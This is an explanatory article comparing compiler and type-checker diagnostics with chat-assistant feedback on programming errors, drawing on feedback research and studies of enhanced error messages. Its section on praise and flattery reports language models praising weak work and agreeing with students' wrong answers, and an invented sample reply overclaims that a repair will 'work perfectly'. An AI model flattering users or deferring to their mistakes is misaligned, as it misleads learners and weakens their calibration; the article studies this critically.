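# Deterministic tool feedback and conversational AI feedback: effects on learning, calibration and reliability

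## What are the two kinds of feedback?

People who write programs or formal proofs can get feedback on their mistakes from two kinds of software. Deterministic tool feedback is the output of a program that applies fixed rules and gives the same verdict on the same input. Conversational AI feedback is an explanation, hint or answer that a language model writes in ordinary language, and the user can usually ask follow-up questions. Programmers have used the first kind since the 1950s and the second mostly since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many now use both on the same error. The comparison also matters to people who oversee AI systems, because they too rely on software to point out faults, and the developers of that software have to decide whether it should present its findings more like a compiler or more like a chat partner.

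### The tools

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a programming language. A compiler translates this text into instructions that a computer can run, and prints an error message if the text breaks the language's rules. Python, a language common in beginners' courses, uses an interpreter, which runs the program step by step and reports many errors only when it reaches them. The division is not strict, so *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) uses the single term "programming error messages" for both. Such a message is a diagnostic, meaning that it identifies what failed a check and where. An enhanced error message is a compiler message that a person or program has rewritten or extended to make it easier to understand.

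Every value in a program has a type, such as a whole number or a piece of text, which determines which operations are valid on it. Before the code runs, a type checker verifies that each operation receives a value of a valid type. Many compilers include a type checker, and Python programmers can add one, such as mypy.

A test suite is a set of examples, each pairing an input with the output the programmer expects. A small program runs the code on every input and compares the results with the expected outputs. A failing test case is one for which the code gives the wrong output. The suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

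Proof assistants check mathematics roughly as type checkers check code. The user writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean or Rocq checks that every step follows from earlier definitions and theorems, down to basic axioms. Lean checks continuously as the user types and displays what remains to prove. Proof assistants demand a lot of detail, and the *Introduction* to a Lean textbook for people new to proofs acknowledges that they can be "fussy and unforgiving".

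Language models work differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the usual training process in its *Glossary*. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next word from the words before it. The model is not especially good at answering questions at that stage, so they train it further. This second stage includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative replies and training shifts the model towards the kind they ranked higher. Developers don't program in a rule about adding numbers to text. A model that explains the rule correctly does so from patterns in its training, and the same process can produce a fluent explanation of a rule that does not exist. Some developers also use a language model as an AI critic, which points out faults in another model's output to help a human judge it.

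### One bug, two replies

Here is a Python program of two lines with one mistake in it.

```python
age = input("How old are you? ")
print("Next year you will be", age + 1)
```

The first line asks a question and stores whatever the user types. Python stores it as text even if the user types digits, so for a user of 41 the program holds the characters "41" and not the number. The second line then tries to add the number 1 to a piece of text. If the file is named `age.py`, mypy prints:

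```
age.py:2: error: Unsupported operand types for + ("str" and "int")  [operator]
```

A chat assistant's reply to the same two lines will vary. This one is invented, in a typical style:

> Great question, this one trips up almost everybody! `input()` always gives you text, even when the user types a number, so Python can't add 1 to it. Just convert the answer first: `age = int(input("How old are you? "))`. After that your program will work perfectly. Would you like to see how to handle decimals too?

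The diagnostic contains a file name, a line number, the operation that failed and the two types involved, `str` (text) and `int` (whole numbers). The word in square brackets identifies the check, which mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* lists in a fixed catalogue with checks for undefined names and missing return values. A beginner may not know that an operand is a value that an operation works on, and the message does not define the term. It also omits the source of the problem, which is in line 1, and the fix.

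Mypy cannot supply the right repair, because two different changes, both legal Python, would clear its error. Converting the text to a number makes the program print 42, and turning the 1 into text, as `age + "1"`, makes it print 411. Only someone who knows what the program is for can choose between them. The program has no specification, which is a precise statement of what a program or proof should establish.

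The chat reply fills these gaps. It explains the cause in plain words, traces it to the first line, and supplies a repair based on a sensible guess about the purpose. It could instead have guessed that the number should become text, as an older assistant did with `5 + 'hello'` in a real conversation reproduced in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026). That repair suited that case but would have produced 411 in this one. The invented reply doesn't indicate how sure the reader should be of each part, and its claim that the program will "work perfectly" is false. If the user types "forty-one", the conversion fails and the program stops with an error. Mypy reports no errors in the repaired program either.

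The reader can confirm the diagnostic by running the original program and typing 41. Python stops with `TypeError: can only concatenate str (not "int") to str`. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, shows the same message for `'2' + 2`. The reader has to check each claim in the chat reply separately. Running the repaired program and typing 41 supports the explanation and the repair. It also seems to support "work perfectly", but the reader will find the flaw only by thinking to type a word. No test of the program can check the claim that the mistake trips up almost everybody.

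The older assistant told its user that it had no machine to run code on. Many current assistants can run code, and when a reply includes the output of a real run, that output is deterministic tool feedback within a conversation.

### Four properties that people run together

Diagnostics and chat replies differ in at least four properties that need to be separated. If a person does better with one than with the other, we can't tell from that alone which difference was responsible.

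Feedback is repeatable if the same input gives the same output every time. Mypy's output for the age program is repeatable as long as the version and settings stay fixed. PyTamaro's *TypeError*, a help page for a teaching library, notes that the wording of the error message differs slightly between versions of Python and between checking tools. Chat replies vary because a model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Anthropic warns its customers that identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely word.

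Even at temperature 0, a language model can give different replies to the same request because of rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits. Servers process many users' requests together, and the order changes with the size of the batch. The tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the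 processors as further causes.

This variation is not a fixed trait of language models. When the Thinking Machines engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were the same. The AI company Cohere offers a weaker control, a "seed" number that makes its chat model repeat an answer, though a model update may change the answer. Repeatability also has little to do with correctness. Both birthplaces were right, since Queens is in New York City, and a model can give the same wrong answer 1,000 times. In the experiments in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code each time, and all of them were correct.

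Feedback is checkable if the reader can confirm it without trusting its source. A checkable finding can still be wrong. According to the mypy documentation, one of mypy's checks, on an advanced feature called metaclasses, may report faults that do not exist. The reported location can also mislead. When a colon is missing, Python's arrows may point at the word after the gap, and according to the tutorial, the marked place is not always the one to fix. The absence of a message is even weaker evidence. By default, mypy skips any function without type annotations, and according to mypy's *common issues*, even `2 + 'a'` then produces no error. Wrapping the age program in such a function would remove the error message but leave the bug.

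Designers can choose how long feedback is. The instructions for an AI tutor in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) call for everyday words, short sentences and "One idea per sentence". Compilers can print pages of output about a single mistake.

Social cues are features that lead people to react to software as they would to a person. *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents* (Feine, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2019) gives small talk, gestures and facial expressions as examples and sorts the cues into verbal, visual, auditory and invisible ones. The cues in text chat are mostly verbal. The sample tutoring exchanges in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contain many, such as "Of course", "No problem" and "Yes, exactly!" A developer could instruct the same model to drop these phrases without changing the technical content.

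Many forms of feedback have some of the four properties and lack others.

| Feedback | Repeatable | Checkable | Brief | Free of social cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker's message | Yes, with fixed version and settings | Usually, by running the line | Usually | Yes |
| Typical chat reply | Not by default | In part | Only on request | No |
| Expert's brief note | No | Usually | Yes | Mostly |
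| Failing test case from a model | The run is, the writing is not | Yes, if the reader knows the right output | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine's score | On one thread with fixed settings | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Chat answer that cites evidence | Not by default | Yes, at the price of reading the source | Rarely | No |

An experienced colleague might look at the age program and write "age is text, convert it". The note is as short as mypy's message and as easy to test, but the colleague might word it differently tomorrow or miss the bug. Even a note this short is also social, because the reader knows who wrote it.

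A model might instead supply a test case with input 41 and expected output 42. Another request might produce a different test, but anyone can rerun this one, and it fails on the original program and passes on the repaired one. However, the expected output can be wrong. If the model had written 43, the test would fail every time on a correct program, and only a reader who knows what the program should do would catch the mistake.

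A chess engine's score is a different kind of feedback from a compiler error, though it looks as exact. Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, rates a position with a number, scaled by its developers so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Stockfish supplies the score and its top-ranked move, while chess websites add labels such as "blunder". Whether its results are repeatable depends on the setup. In *stockfish different evaluation values*, a forum discussion where Guenther and elcabesa (2018) explain the effect, a user ran the search twice on two processor threads and got two different best moves, with scores of −0.52 and −0.50. On a single thread the search is deterministic, but syzygy (2023), in *Stockfish randomicity*, calls this "a kind of fake determinism", because changing the size of the engine's memory table changes its moves. A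 player can check a forced checkmate by following it move by move, but otherwise has almost no way to confirm the engine's odds, because a single game ends in a win, a draw or a loss whatever the odds were.

A chat answer with citations lets the reader check its sources. Developers often produce such answers by fetching documents and passing them to the model with the question, and Anthropic notes that the result depends on the quality and relevance of those documents. A link to the exact paragraph lets the reader quickly check whether the cited page supports the claim, but the reader still has to find out whether the page is right.

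### What researchers measure

Supported performance is how well someone does a task while the help is present. A student who repairs eight of ten programs with a chat assistant open scores eight. Retained skill is how well the person does later, without the help. A week later, with the assistant closed, the same student may repair five. Transfer is the use of a skill in a different setting from the one where the person learned it. For example, the student might learn to ask where a bad value in a program came from, then use that question to track down a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

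Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of ten answers is well calibrated if nine are right and overconfident if only five are. Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, for example handing in the age program because of the assistant's assurance that it would work perfectly. Verification effort is the time and skill needed to confirm that a piece of feedback is correct. Checking the repair to the age program takes a few seconds at the keyboard, while checking an alleged gap in a long proof might take a specialist days.

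Researchers prefer to test whether feedback affects any of these outcomes with a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets which version. If students choose for themselves, those who pick the chat assistant may be weaker or keener from the start. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a later difference too large to be explained by luck is evidence that the feedback caused it. *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* used this design to compare types of error message among 8,762 students from 146 countries in an open online programming course.

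Trials report results in seconds, test points or programs repaired, which makes them hard to compare. Cohen's d, a standardized effect size, puts them on one scale:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and "pooled" means that the calculation combines the spread of both groups. If group A averages 75 points, group B averages 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average member of group A would then do better than about 69% of group B. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same five-point difference gives a d of 1.0 if the standard deviation is only 5, so a modest gain can look large in a class whose scores are close together. Larger samples give a more precise estimate of d. With 50 people in each group, a measured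 d of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in sampling, of about 0.1 to 0.9. With 500 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.37 to 0.63.

### The questions

Do people fix errors faster with a diagnostic, a conversation, or a diagnostic reworded by a model, and does the answer change as they gain experience? If help makes them faster, how much of the gain remains once it is removed? Which kind of feedback leaves them with an accurate sense of what they know, and how often do they accept feedback that is wrong? Where one kind works better, which of the four properties explains the difference? When an AI system's work is too long or too hard for a person to check unaided, would a short list of findings that the person can confirm one at a time help more than an explanation?

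## Does it matter who or what gives the feedback?

Psychologists and education researchers have studied feedback for about a century, but few of their studies involved compilers and almost none involved language models. This research cannot settle whether deterministic tools or conversational AI give better feedback, but it helps predict the effects of each because it covers several ways they differ: how much information the feedback contains, whether it seems to come from a person, and how often it arrives.

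### Feedback that lowers performance

Kluger and DeNisi's (1996) meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 131 studies, with more than 12,000 participants, that compared people who received feedback on a task with people who did not. Feedback improved performance on average, with a d of about 0.4, but in roughly a third of the comparisons the people who received it did worse. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain which comparisons these were.

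Kluger and DeNisi explain the effects of feedback by where it directs attention, which can be to the details of the task, to how hard one is trying, or to oneself. Their results suggest that feedback works less well the closer attention gets to the self. A student who reads "the minus sign in line 3 should be a plus" knows what to do next, while one who reads "you are in the bottom fifth of the class" may think about their classmates instead of the work. The theory is incomplete because, as Kluger and DeNisi acknowledged, the effect also depends on features of the task, which researchers understood poorly.

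This theory implies that mypy's message about the age program is well designed, because it doesn't mention the programmer. It also implies that the invented chat reply, which opens with "Great question, this one trips up almost everybody!", would probably work better without that sentence. But the wording of a message only partly determines where attention goes. A beginner who gets thirty error messages after an hour's work may conclude that they have no talent for programming, even though every message is about the code. A kind sentence might bring that beginner's attention back to the task.

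### How much the feedback explains

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, pooled 435 studies from educational settings, with about 61,000 participants. The average effect size (d) was 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme results, and 17% of the effects were negative. They also sorted some of the effects by kind of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | What the learner receives | Effects pooled | Average d (confidence interval) |
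|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence | 39 | 0.24 (0.06 to 0.43) |
| Corrective | Right or wrong, and typically the right answer | 238 | 0.46 (0.39 to 0.55) |
| High-information | The same, plus help with monitoring one's own attention, emotions or motivation | 42 | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.15) |

They conclude that students benefit most from feedback that explains what mistake they made, why they made it and how to avoid it next time. The ranking fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory, because a reward or a punishment contains almost no information about the task. It also fits the results on motivation, where 21% of the effects were negative, most of them from rewards and punishments.

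The order of the three kinds of feedback is more certain than the sizes of their effects. Nobody assigned students to them at random, so the studies of high-information feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the subject or the length of the course. Journals also seem to have favoured large effects, since the average was 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations. Studies that only compared students before and after the feedback averaged 0.63, while those with a control group averaged 0.42. The before-and-after figure includes whatever else the students learned in the meantime, so 0.42 is the better estimate, and it is close to the figure from 1996.

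In this scheme, mypy's diagnostic falls slightly short of corrective feedback because it leaves out the right answer. The chat reply gives both the answer and the reason. Neither helps learners monitor their own work, though a chat assistant could by adding "when an operation fails, check where each value came from". If the ranking holds for programming, a good explanation should teach more than a bare diagnostic.

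That prediction depends on the explanation being right. Half of the effects that Wisniewski and colleagues pooled date from 1985 or earlier, when the information came from teachers or from programs with fixed answers. A fluent explanation of a rule that does not exist looks like high-information feedback, but its effect cannot be predicted from the average of 0.99.

The ranking also does not show that longer replies work better, because Wisniewski and colleagues did not sort the studies by length. The advice to check where each value came from takes one sentence, but it may give the reader more information than two pages of compiler output about a missing bracket.

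### Asking a person, asking a machine

*Person- versus computer-mediated feedback* (Kluger and Adler, 1993) compared the two sources. Participants got feedback automatically, only on request, or not at all, and either a person or a computer provided it. They were more likely to request feedback from the computer. Feedback from the person lowered performance compared with a condition in which a person was present but gave none, so the person's presence alone does not explain the drop. The effect also depended on participants' self-esteem and on how self-conscious they were. Kluger and DeNisi's theory would predict this if hearing feedback from another person draws attention to oneself. Both sources reduced motivation compared with no feedback.

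People may avoid asking for feedback because asking reveals that they need help. *The Effects of Information Technology and the Perceived Mood of the Feedback Giver on Feedback Seeking* reports a laboratory experiment on this fear of losing face. Participants sought feedback more often when a computer generated it, and also when a computer only passed it on from a person. In the second case a person still knew about the request, so part of the increase must come from not having to face that person while asking.

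Compilers and chat assistants both relieve students of having to ask for help in front of others. A student who would never raise a hand in a lecture can run mypy forty times in an evening, or ask a chatbot the same question five ways. This privacy gives both tools an advantage over a teacher, but it gives neither much advantage over the other.

The source of feedback seems to affect learning less than it affects whether people ask for feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues found no significant difference between spoken feedback, written feedback and feedback by video, audio or computer. Feedback between students had a larger average effect than feedback from teachers, 0.85 against 0.47, but the figure for students comes from only eight studies. *Automated feedback and writing*, a meta-analysis of software that comments on students' texts, found an average effect of 0.55 (in Hedges' g, which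 is nearly the same as d) across 20 studies with 2,828 participants. Feedback from a machine can therefore improve students' work, but these studies did not test whether a teacher would have improved it more.

Unlike the computer in the 1993 experiment, a chatbot converses like a person. People respond socially even to much simpler programs. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass of Stanford University, a computer praised people for their contributions to a guessing game. Participants who knew that the praise had no connection with what they had done felt about as good about their performance, and about the computer, as those who believed it was sincere. A chat assistant that praises and consoles might therefore bring back some of the self-consciousness that Kluger and Adler saw with a human source, though the older experiments cannot show how much.

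### Praise and flattery

Wisniewski and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, report that praise of the person is the least effective kind of feedback. Language models give a lot of praise, and researchers treat the excess as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise of the person ("you're a natural"), the process ("you tested that carefully") and the outcome ("this is an excellent program"). Most of the excessive praise in its tests was of the outcome.

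Under Kluger and DeNisi's theory, praising the person is risky because it draws attention to the self. Undeserved praise of the outcome raises a different concern, because it keeps attention on the work but gives false information about it. A student whose weak program is called "excellent" has no reason to revise it and may overestimate their own skill, which is a calibration error.

Sycophancy also includes agreeing with a user who is wrong, with or without compliments. For *Check My Work?* (2025), Arvin gave OpenAI language models multiple-choice questions in high-school and college subjects and varied what a simulated student said about the answer. Compared with no suggestion, the models did better when the student suggested the right answer and worse when the student suggested a wrong one. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern in almost every subject. The effect was smaller in more capable models,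 and much more capable ones have appeared since, so its size in 2025 is weak evidence about a current tutor. The experiment also had no human learners.

If the effect persists, it hurts the students who most need correction, because students who mention a misconception get worse feedback, while those who mention the right answer get better feedback. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) says this is likely to widen the gap between more and less knowledgeable students, and adds that few experiments have followed real people through long conversations with a model. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) calls for standard tests of sycophancy in AI tutors.

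Mypy cannot make this error. If a programmer is certain that `age` is a number and says so in a comment above the line, mypy will still report that it is text. A chat assistant, by contrast, takes the programmer's opinion as part of its input. Mypy's advantage here is separate from repeatability, because a chat model that always gave the same reply to the same message could still give different replies to a confident student and a doubtful one.

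### How much help to give

More help lets a student finish an exercise but may take away the thinking the exercise was meant to prompt, while less help forces the student to think but may leave them stuck. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who build tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, called this the assistance dilemma in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007). Some later experiments with tutoring software supported a middle level of help but did not establish how to find that level for a given student and task.

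Compilers and type checkers give a mostly fixed level of help. Mypy gives the same message about the age program to a first-week student and a programmer with twenty years' experience, and both must find the cause and choose a repair themselves. This may be too little help for the beginner. A typical chat reply includes the corrected line, which may be too much, but a teacher can instruct the chat assistant to hold back the repair, or the student can ask for a hint. Students may not settle for a hint when a complete answer is one click away. Trials that take the AI help away and then test the students give more direct evidence on this.

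### How often feedback should come

Koedinger and Aleven's dilemma arises because performance during practice is a poor measure of learning. In *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) describe an experiment by Landauer and Bjork in which people learned the names of imaginary characters and took three practice tests on each name. When the tests on a name followed one another immediately, people got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. When four or five other items separated the tests, they got about 43% right during practice and 41% half an hour later. An instructor who watched only the practice session would have chosen the worse schedule. Learners can misjudge schedules too. In a study of keyboard training that Schmidt and Bjork cite, trainees learned the least from the schedules they liked best.

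That experiment varied the spacing of tests, but Schmidt and Bjork make a similar claim about feedback. They argue that frequent information about errors improves performance during practice but can weaken later performance once the feedback stops. Motor learning researchers, who study how people learn physical movements, call this the guidance hypothesis. Feedback guides learners to the right movement, so they come to rely on it and get less practice at noticing errors unaided.

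Textbooks teach the hypothesis as a basic principle, but the evidence for it is weak. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of less frequent feedback, either during practice or later, and judged the studies far too small to give a reliable answer. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covered 37 studies. Less frequent feedback had a slight advantage of 0.06 immediately after practice and 0.21 after a delay, as the hypothesis predicts, but chance could easily produce differences of that size.

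Single experiments have produced conflicting results on whether feedback on every attempt is best for learning. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, four groups practised a balance task with feedback on none, 33%, 67% or all of the attempts. Only the 67% group improved and kept the improvement, and no group did better than the others on a second balance task. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned to coordinate the joints of an arm with sound as feedback on the movement. Those who heard it on every attempt retained the skill better than those who heard it on half.

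If constant feedback harms retention in programming, compilers and type checkers are at least as likely as chatbots to cause that harm. Many code editors run a type checker in the background and underline a fault seconds after the programmer types it, and Lean does the same for proofs. The student never has to work out alone whether a line is valid. A chat assistant usually gives feedback only when the student asks.

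The two kinds of dependence may not be equally harmful. Schmidt and Bjork argue that training should prepare people for the conditions in which they will use the skill. Working programmers almost always have a compiler or an interpreter, so a programmer who relies on one to catch a missing bracket loses little. Relying on the tool does harm when it cannot detect a fault. If a student "repairs" the age program by turning the 1 into text, the underline disappears but the program prints 411. A student who has learned to stop when the underline disappears will hand in the faulty program.

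### Where the predictions conflict

Wisniewski and colleagues' ranking favours feedback that explains more, and the assistance dilemma is a warning against helping too much. Information and help are different things, however. For the age program a chat assistant could write any of these:

- Change line 1 to `age = int(input("How old are you? "))`.
- `input()` always gives you text, even when the user types digits.
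- Which line gives `age` its value, and what type does it have after that?

The corrected line fixes the error for the student without explaining it, so both the ranking and the dilemma are reasons against using it. The sentence about `input()` explains the error and leaves the student to fix it. The question gives the least information and leaves the student the most to do. The sentence ranks above the question, but the dilemma doesn't settle which to use, because a student who has never heard of types can't answer the question, while one who learned about them last week may need only a hint.

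Privacy creates a conflict that is harder to remove by design. Kluger and Adler's result suggests that students will ask a machine for help they would not request from a teacher, which helps those who would otherwise stay stuck. But embarrassment also made people try for a while before asking. Students who can ask without embarrassment may ask sooner and more often, including about problems they could have solved in another five minutes.

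## How do programmers use compiler and type checker messages?

A diagnostic can help only if the programmer reads it, understands it and then looks in the right place. The last step is often the hardest, because a compiler reports where its check failed, and the mistake may be somewhere else.

### How a compiler produces a message

A compiler first splits the program into tokens, which are its words and punctuation marks. A parser then reads the tokens in order and groups them according to the language's grammar. It reports an error at the first token that cannot continue a valid program. This Java program contains one mistake:

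```
1  class Age {
2      static int next(int age) {
3          return age + 1;
4
5      public static void main(String[] args) {
6          System.out.println(next(41));
7      }
8  }
```

Line 4 is missing the closing brace that should end the method `next`. The parser continues past it because a method can have any number of lines. It stops at `public` in line 5 because Java doesn't allow that word inside a method, and the standard Java compiler reports "illegal start of expression". Line 5 is correct, but a beginner who trusts the message will start changing it.

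If the compiler stopped at this point, programmers would have to run it again after every repair to find the next error. Most parsers therefore skip or insert a few tokens and continue. When this change differs from what the programmer meant, it creates new errors. Here the brace in line 8, which should close the class, closes `next` instead, so the compiler reaches the end of the file with the class still open and reports that as well. Some versions also report a missing semicolon in line 5. *Effective Compiler Error Message Enhancement for Novice Programming Students* (Becker, Glanville and colleagues, 2016) calls these follow-on reports cascading errors, which disappear once the programmer repairs the original one. It cites the usual advice to beginners to fix the first error, ignore the rest and recompile.

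Type checkers can also report a different place from the mistake. Mypy reported line 2 of the age program, although the sensible fix was in line 1. Often no single place is wrong. If a programmer spells a variable `total` in one line and `totl` in another, either spelling could be the intended one. In the seminar report *The Human Factors Impact of Programming Error Messages* (Becker, Denny and colleagues, 2022), Tobias Kohn argues that most programming errors are better seen as inconsistencies between parts of the code.

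Different misunderstandings can also produce the same message. *Enhancing Syntax Error Messages Appears Ineffectual* (Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Carpenter, 2014) compares a student who writes `int z = int x;` with one who writes `Math.min(int x, int y)`. The first doesn't know how to copy a value and the second doesn't know how to pass values to a method, but both get a compiler message to delete the token `int`.

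### What people do with a message

In *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, Barik, Smith and colleagues (2017) tracked the eye movements of 56 software engineering students, with an average of 1.4 years of professional experience, as they repaired ten faults in a library of Java data structures. Participants had five minutes for each fault. A repair counted as correct only if the library then passed its own tests.

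In one task, the researchers misspelled the method name `subList` as `sublist`. The method was labelled `@Override`, which declares that it replaces a method with the same name in a parent class. No parent class had a method called `sublist`, so the compiler reported that the method "must override or implement a supertype method". Only two of 55 participants corrected the spelling. Another 47 cleared the error by deleting the label or adding a dummy `sublist` to the parent class, and six did not finish. In another task, the researchers deleted a method from a parent class, and the compiler reported it as missing from both child classes. Of 54 participants, 49 added the method to the child classes and one restored it to the parent. By contrast, 50 of 55 participants added a missing colon when the message stated that a colon should follow `default`.

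Participants looked at the messages often enough that ignoring them doesn't explain the failures. Between 13% and 25% of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell on messages. These fixations lasted 419 milliseconds on average, against 394 on code and about 275 in earlier research on silent reading of ordinary English. Wrong repairs took about 20 seconds longer than correct ones, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Participants who returned to a message more often were less likely to repair the fault, but this explained only a small part of the difference in success (R² = 0.16, where 1 is a perfect prediction). Rereading probably didn't cause the failures, since people who are stuck have more reason to look again.

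Beginners can get stuck for much longer. Denny and colleagues followed one student who tried to write a Java method to test whether the sum of two numbers is odd. The student spent an hour and a half working through the many syntax errors in the first version, and by the 30th version only one was left. About 20 minutes later, the student submitted a different program and then stopped. None of the 31 versions compiled, so the student never learned that the logic was also wrong. In earlier work by Denny's group, about 70% of students had at least four failed compilations in a row on exercises with a typical solution of eight lines.

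Other students don't read the message until late. For *On Novices' Interaction with Compiler Error Messages*, Prather, Pettit and colleagues (2017) watched a student get the same enhanced message ten times in a row. The student ignored it nine times, then read it and fixed the error.

Researchers have been writing about these problems since the 1960s. The 2019 review *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful*, by Brett Becker and 11 colleagues, covered 330 papers and concluded that error messages cause substantial difficulty, particularly for novices, and could be much better. It also collected design guidelines, which Wilson (2021) lists in a summary with the same title. They include making messages more readable, giving the context of the error, keeping a positive tone, and showing similar errors, hints or solutions.

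The reviewers labelled the support for each guideline as historical, anecdotal or empirical, because some of the advice has long been repeated without being tested. The guidelines can also conflict. Examples and hints make a message longer, while later research cited in *Debugging Without Error Messages* (Salmon, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) favours short messages in plain words. Salmon and colleagues add that a compiler can't easily be both brief and precise, because it would need some knowledge of what the programmer was trying to do.

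### Do enhanced error messages help?

Teachers have tried to solve the problem by rewriting the messages. Denny and colleagues (2014) found no significant effect. Becker (2016), in *An Effective Approach to Enhancing Compiler Error Messages*, found fewer errors and fewer repeated errors. Pettit, Homer and Gee (2017), in *Do Enhanced Compiler Error Messages Help Students?*, tried to resolve the disagreement but called their results inconclusive. All three studied introductory programming courses, with different methods.

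| | Denny and colleagues | Becker | Pettit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Java | Java | C++ |
| Comparison | Random halves of one class of 83 | Two classes of just over 100, a year apart | Four semesters before the change, four after |
| Work | Ten short exercises with the method header supplied | Whole programs over four weeks | About 75 small assignments |
| What the tool recorded | Every compilation | Every compilation in the course's editor | Only programs that students submitted |
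| Main measure | Failed compilations, in total and in a row | Number of errors and repeated errors | Chance of repeating an error |

Denny and colleagues made the fairest comparison because only they assigned students at random, but their study was too small to rule out a useful benefit from enhanced messages. Students with standard messages averaged 79.6 failed compilations (SD 86), and those with enhanced messages averaged 67.3 (SD 69). This gives a d of about 0.16 in favour of the enhanced messages, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.27 (a small harm) to 0.59 (a medium benefit).

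Becker's students averaged 265 errors each with standard messages and 188 with enhanced ones. The difference per student was significant only for the 15 most common messages, and the classes may have differed in ways unrelated to wording. Three of those 15 messages had no enhanced version, which provides a partial check. Two of them were about equally common in both years, as expected if the wording made the difference. The third was noticeably rarer in the second year, perhaps because the groups differed or because help with one error prevented another.

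With enhanced messages, Becker's students made fewer errors on those 15 messages (17,144, down from 24,689) and fewer repeated errors (9,752, down from 13,849). Repeats made up about the same share of errors, 56% with standard messages and 57% with enhanced ones, so once students had made an error they were no less likely to make it again on the next attempt. The drop in repeated errors therefore does not show that students understood the enhanced messages better.

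Pettit and colleagues measured roughly this second quantity, which helps explain why they seem to contradict Becker. The next submission had the same error 13.7% of the time after a standard message and 14.0% after an enhanced one. Their semester-by-semester counts give a repeat rate of 11.4% before enhanced messages were introduced. Afterward, the rate was 14.0% for enhanced messages and 18.8% for those that remained standard. The enhanced messages therefore look harmful compared with earlier semesters but helpful compared with the standard messages in the same semesters. Neither comparison is fair, because the classes differed from year to year and the researchers had chosen the most common errors to enhance.

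The tool may also have changed what students submitted. They could compile at home first, and 17 of the 28 who answered a survey had at least once submitted a program specifically to see an enhanced message. These students added failed compilations to the record because they found the messages useful. In every semester, one student received more than 15% of the class's enhanced messages, so a few people had a large influence on the totals.

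Prather and colleagues tested understanding more directly. In each quiz, students saw a short piece of faulty code with either a standard or an enhanced message, and had to say where the error was, what it was and how to fix it. The 27 students who took all six quizzes, three with each kind of message, gave wrong answers 17% of the time with standard messages and 6% with enhanced ones. When the class then wrote a program under observation, the average score was 67%, compared with 84% to 90% in three earlier semesters. These students lacked access to their old programs, though, and six could not remember the basic structure of a C++ program. Without those six, the average was 84.8%.

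A student who can explain an isolated error may still miss the explanation while working on a whole program. Screen design also affects whether students read explanations. In a pilot study, Prather and colleagues hid the extra explanation behind a button marked "Need More Help?", and most participants, including ones who were struggling, didn't want to press it because it felt almost like cheating or giving up. The researchers changed the label to "More Information". The participants' reluctance fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the self.

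Later work suggests that wording has some effect for people who are just starting to program. Becker and two co-authors (2020) wrote messages following published guidelines and found significantly shorter debugging times among students who had just begun to learn a language. Experience may partly make up for poor wording. Kummerfeld and Kay (2003), in *The Neglected Battle Fields of Syntax Errors*, observed that beginners with a guide to the less intuitive messages could be almost as efficient as more expert students. Teachers can also leave the messages unchanged and teach students to read them. In *Teaching Programming Error Message Understanding*, Bouvier, Lovellette and colleagues (2024) reported that a single lesson improved students' ability to use the messages. Language models have made rewording easy, but Santos and Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, found the reworded messages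 ineffective in practice.

### What static types speed up

A statically typed language, such as Java, checks types before the program runs, while a dynamically typed one, such as Python without mypy, finds a type error only when it reaches the faulty line. Stefan Hanenberg has compared the two in a series of controlled experiments. In *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2010), 49 students spent about 27 hours writing a parser, some with static types and some without. The type system made no difference to development time.

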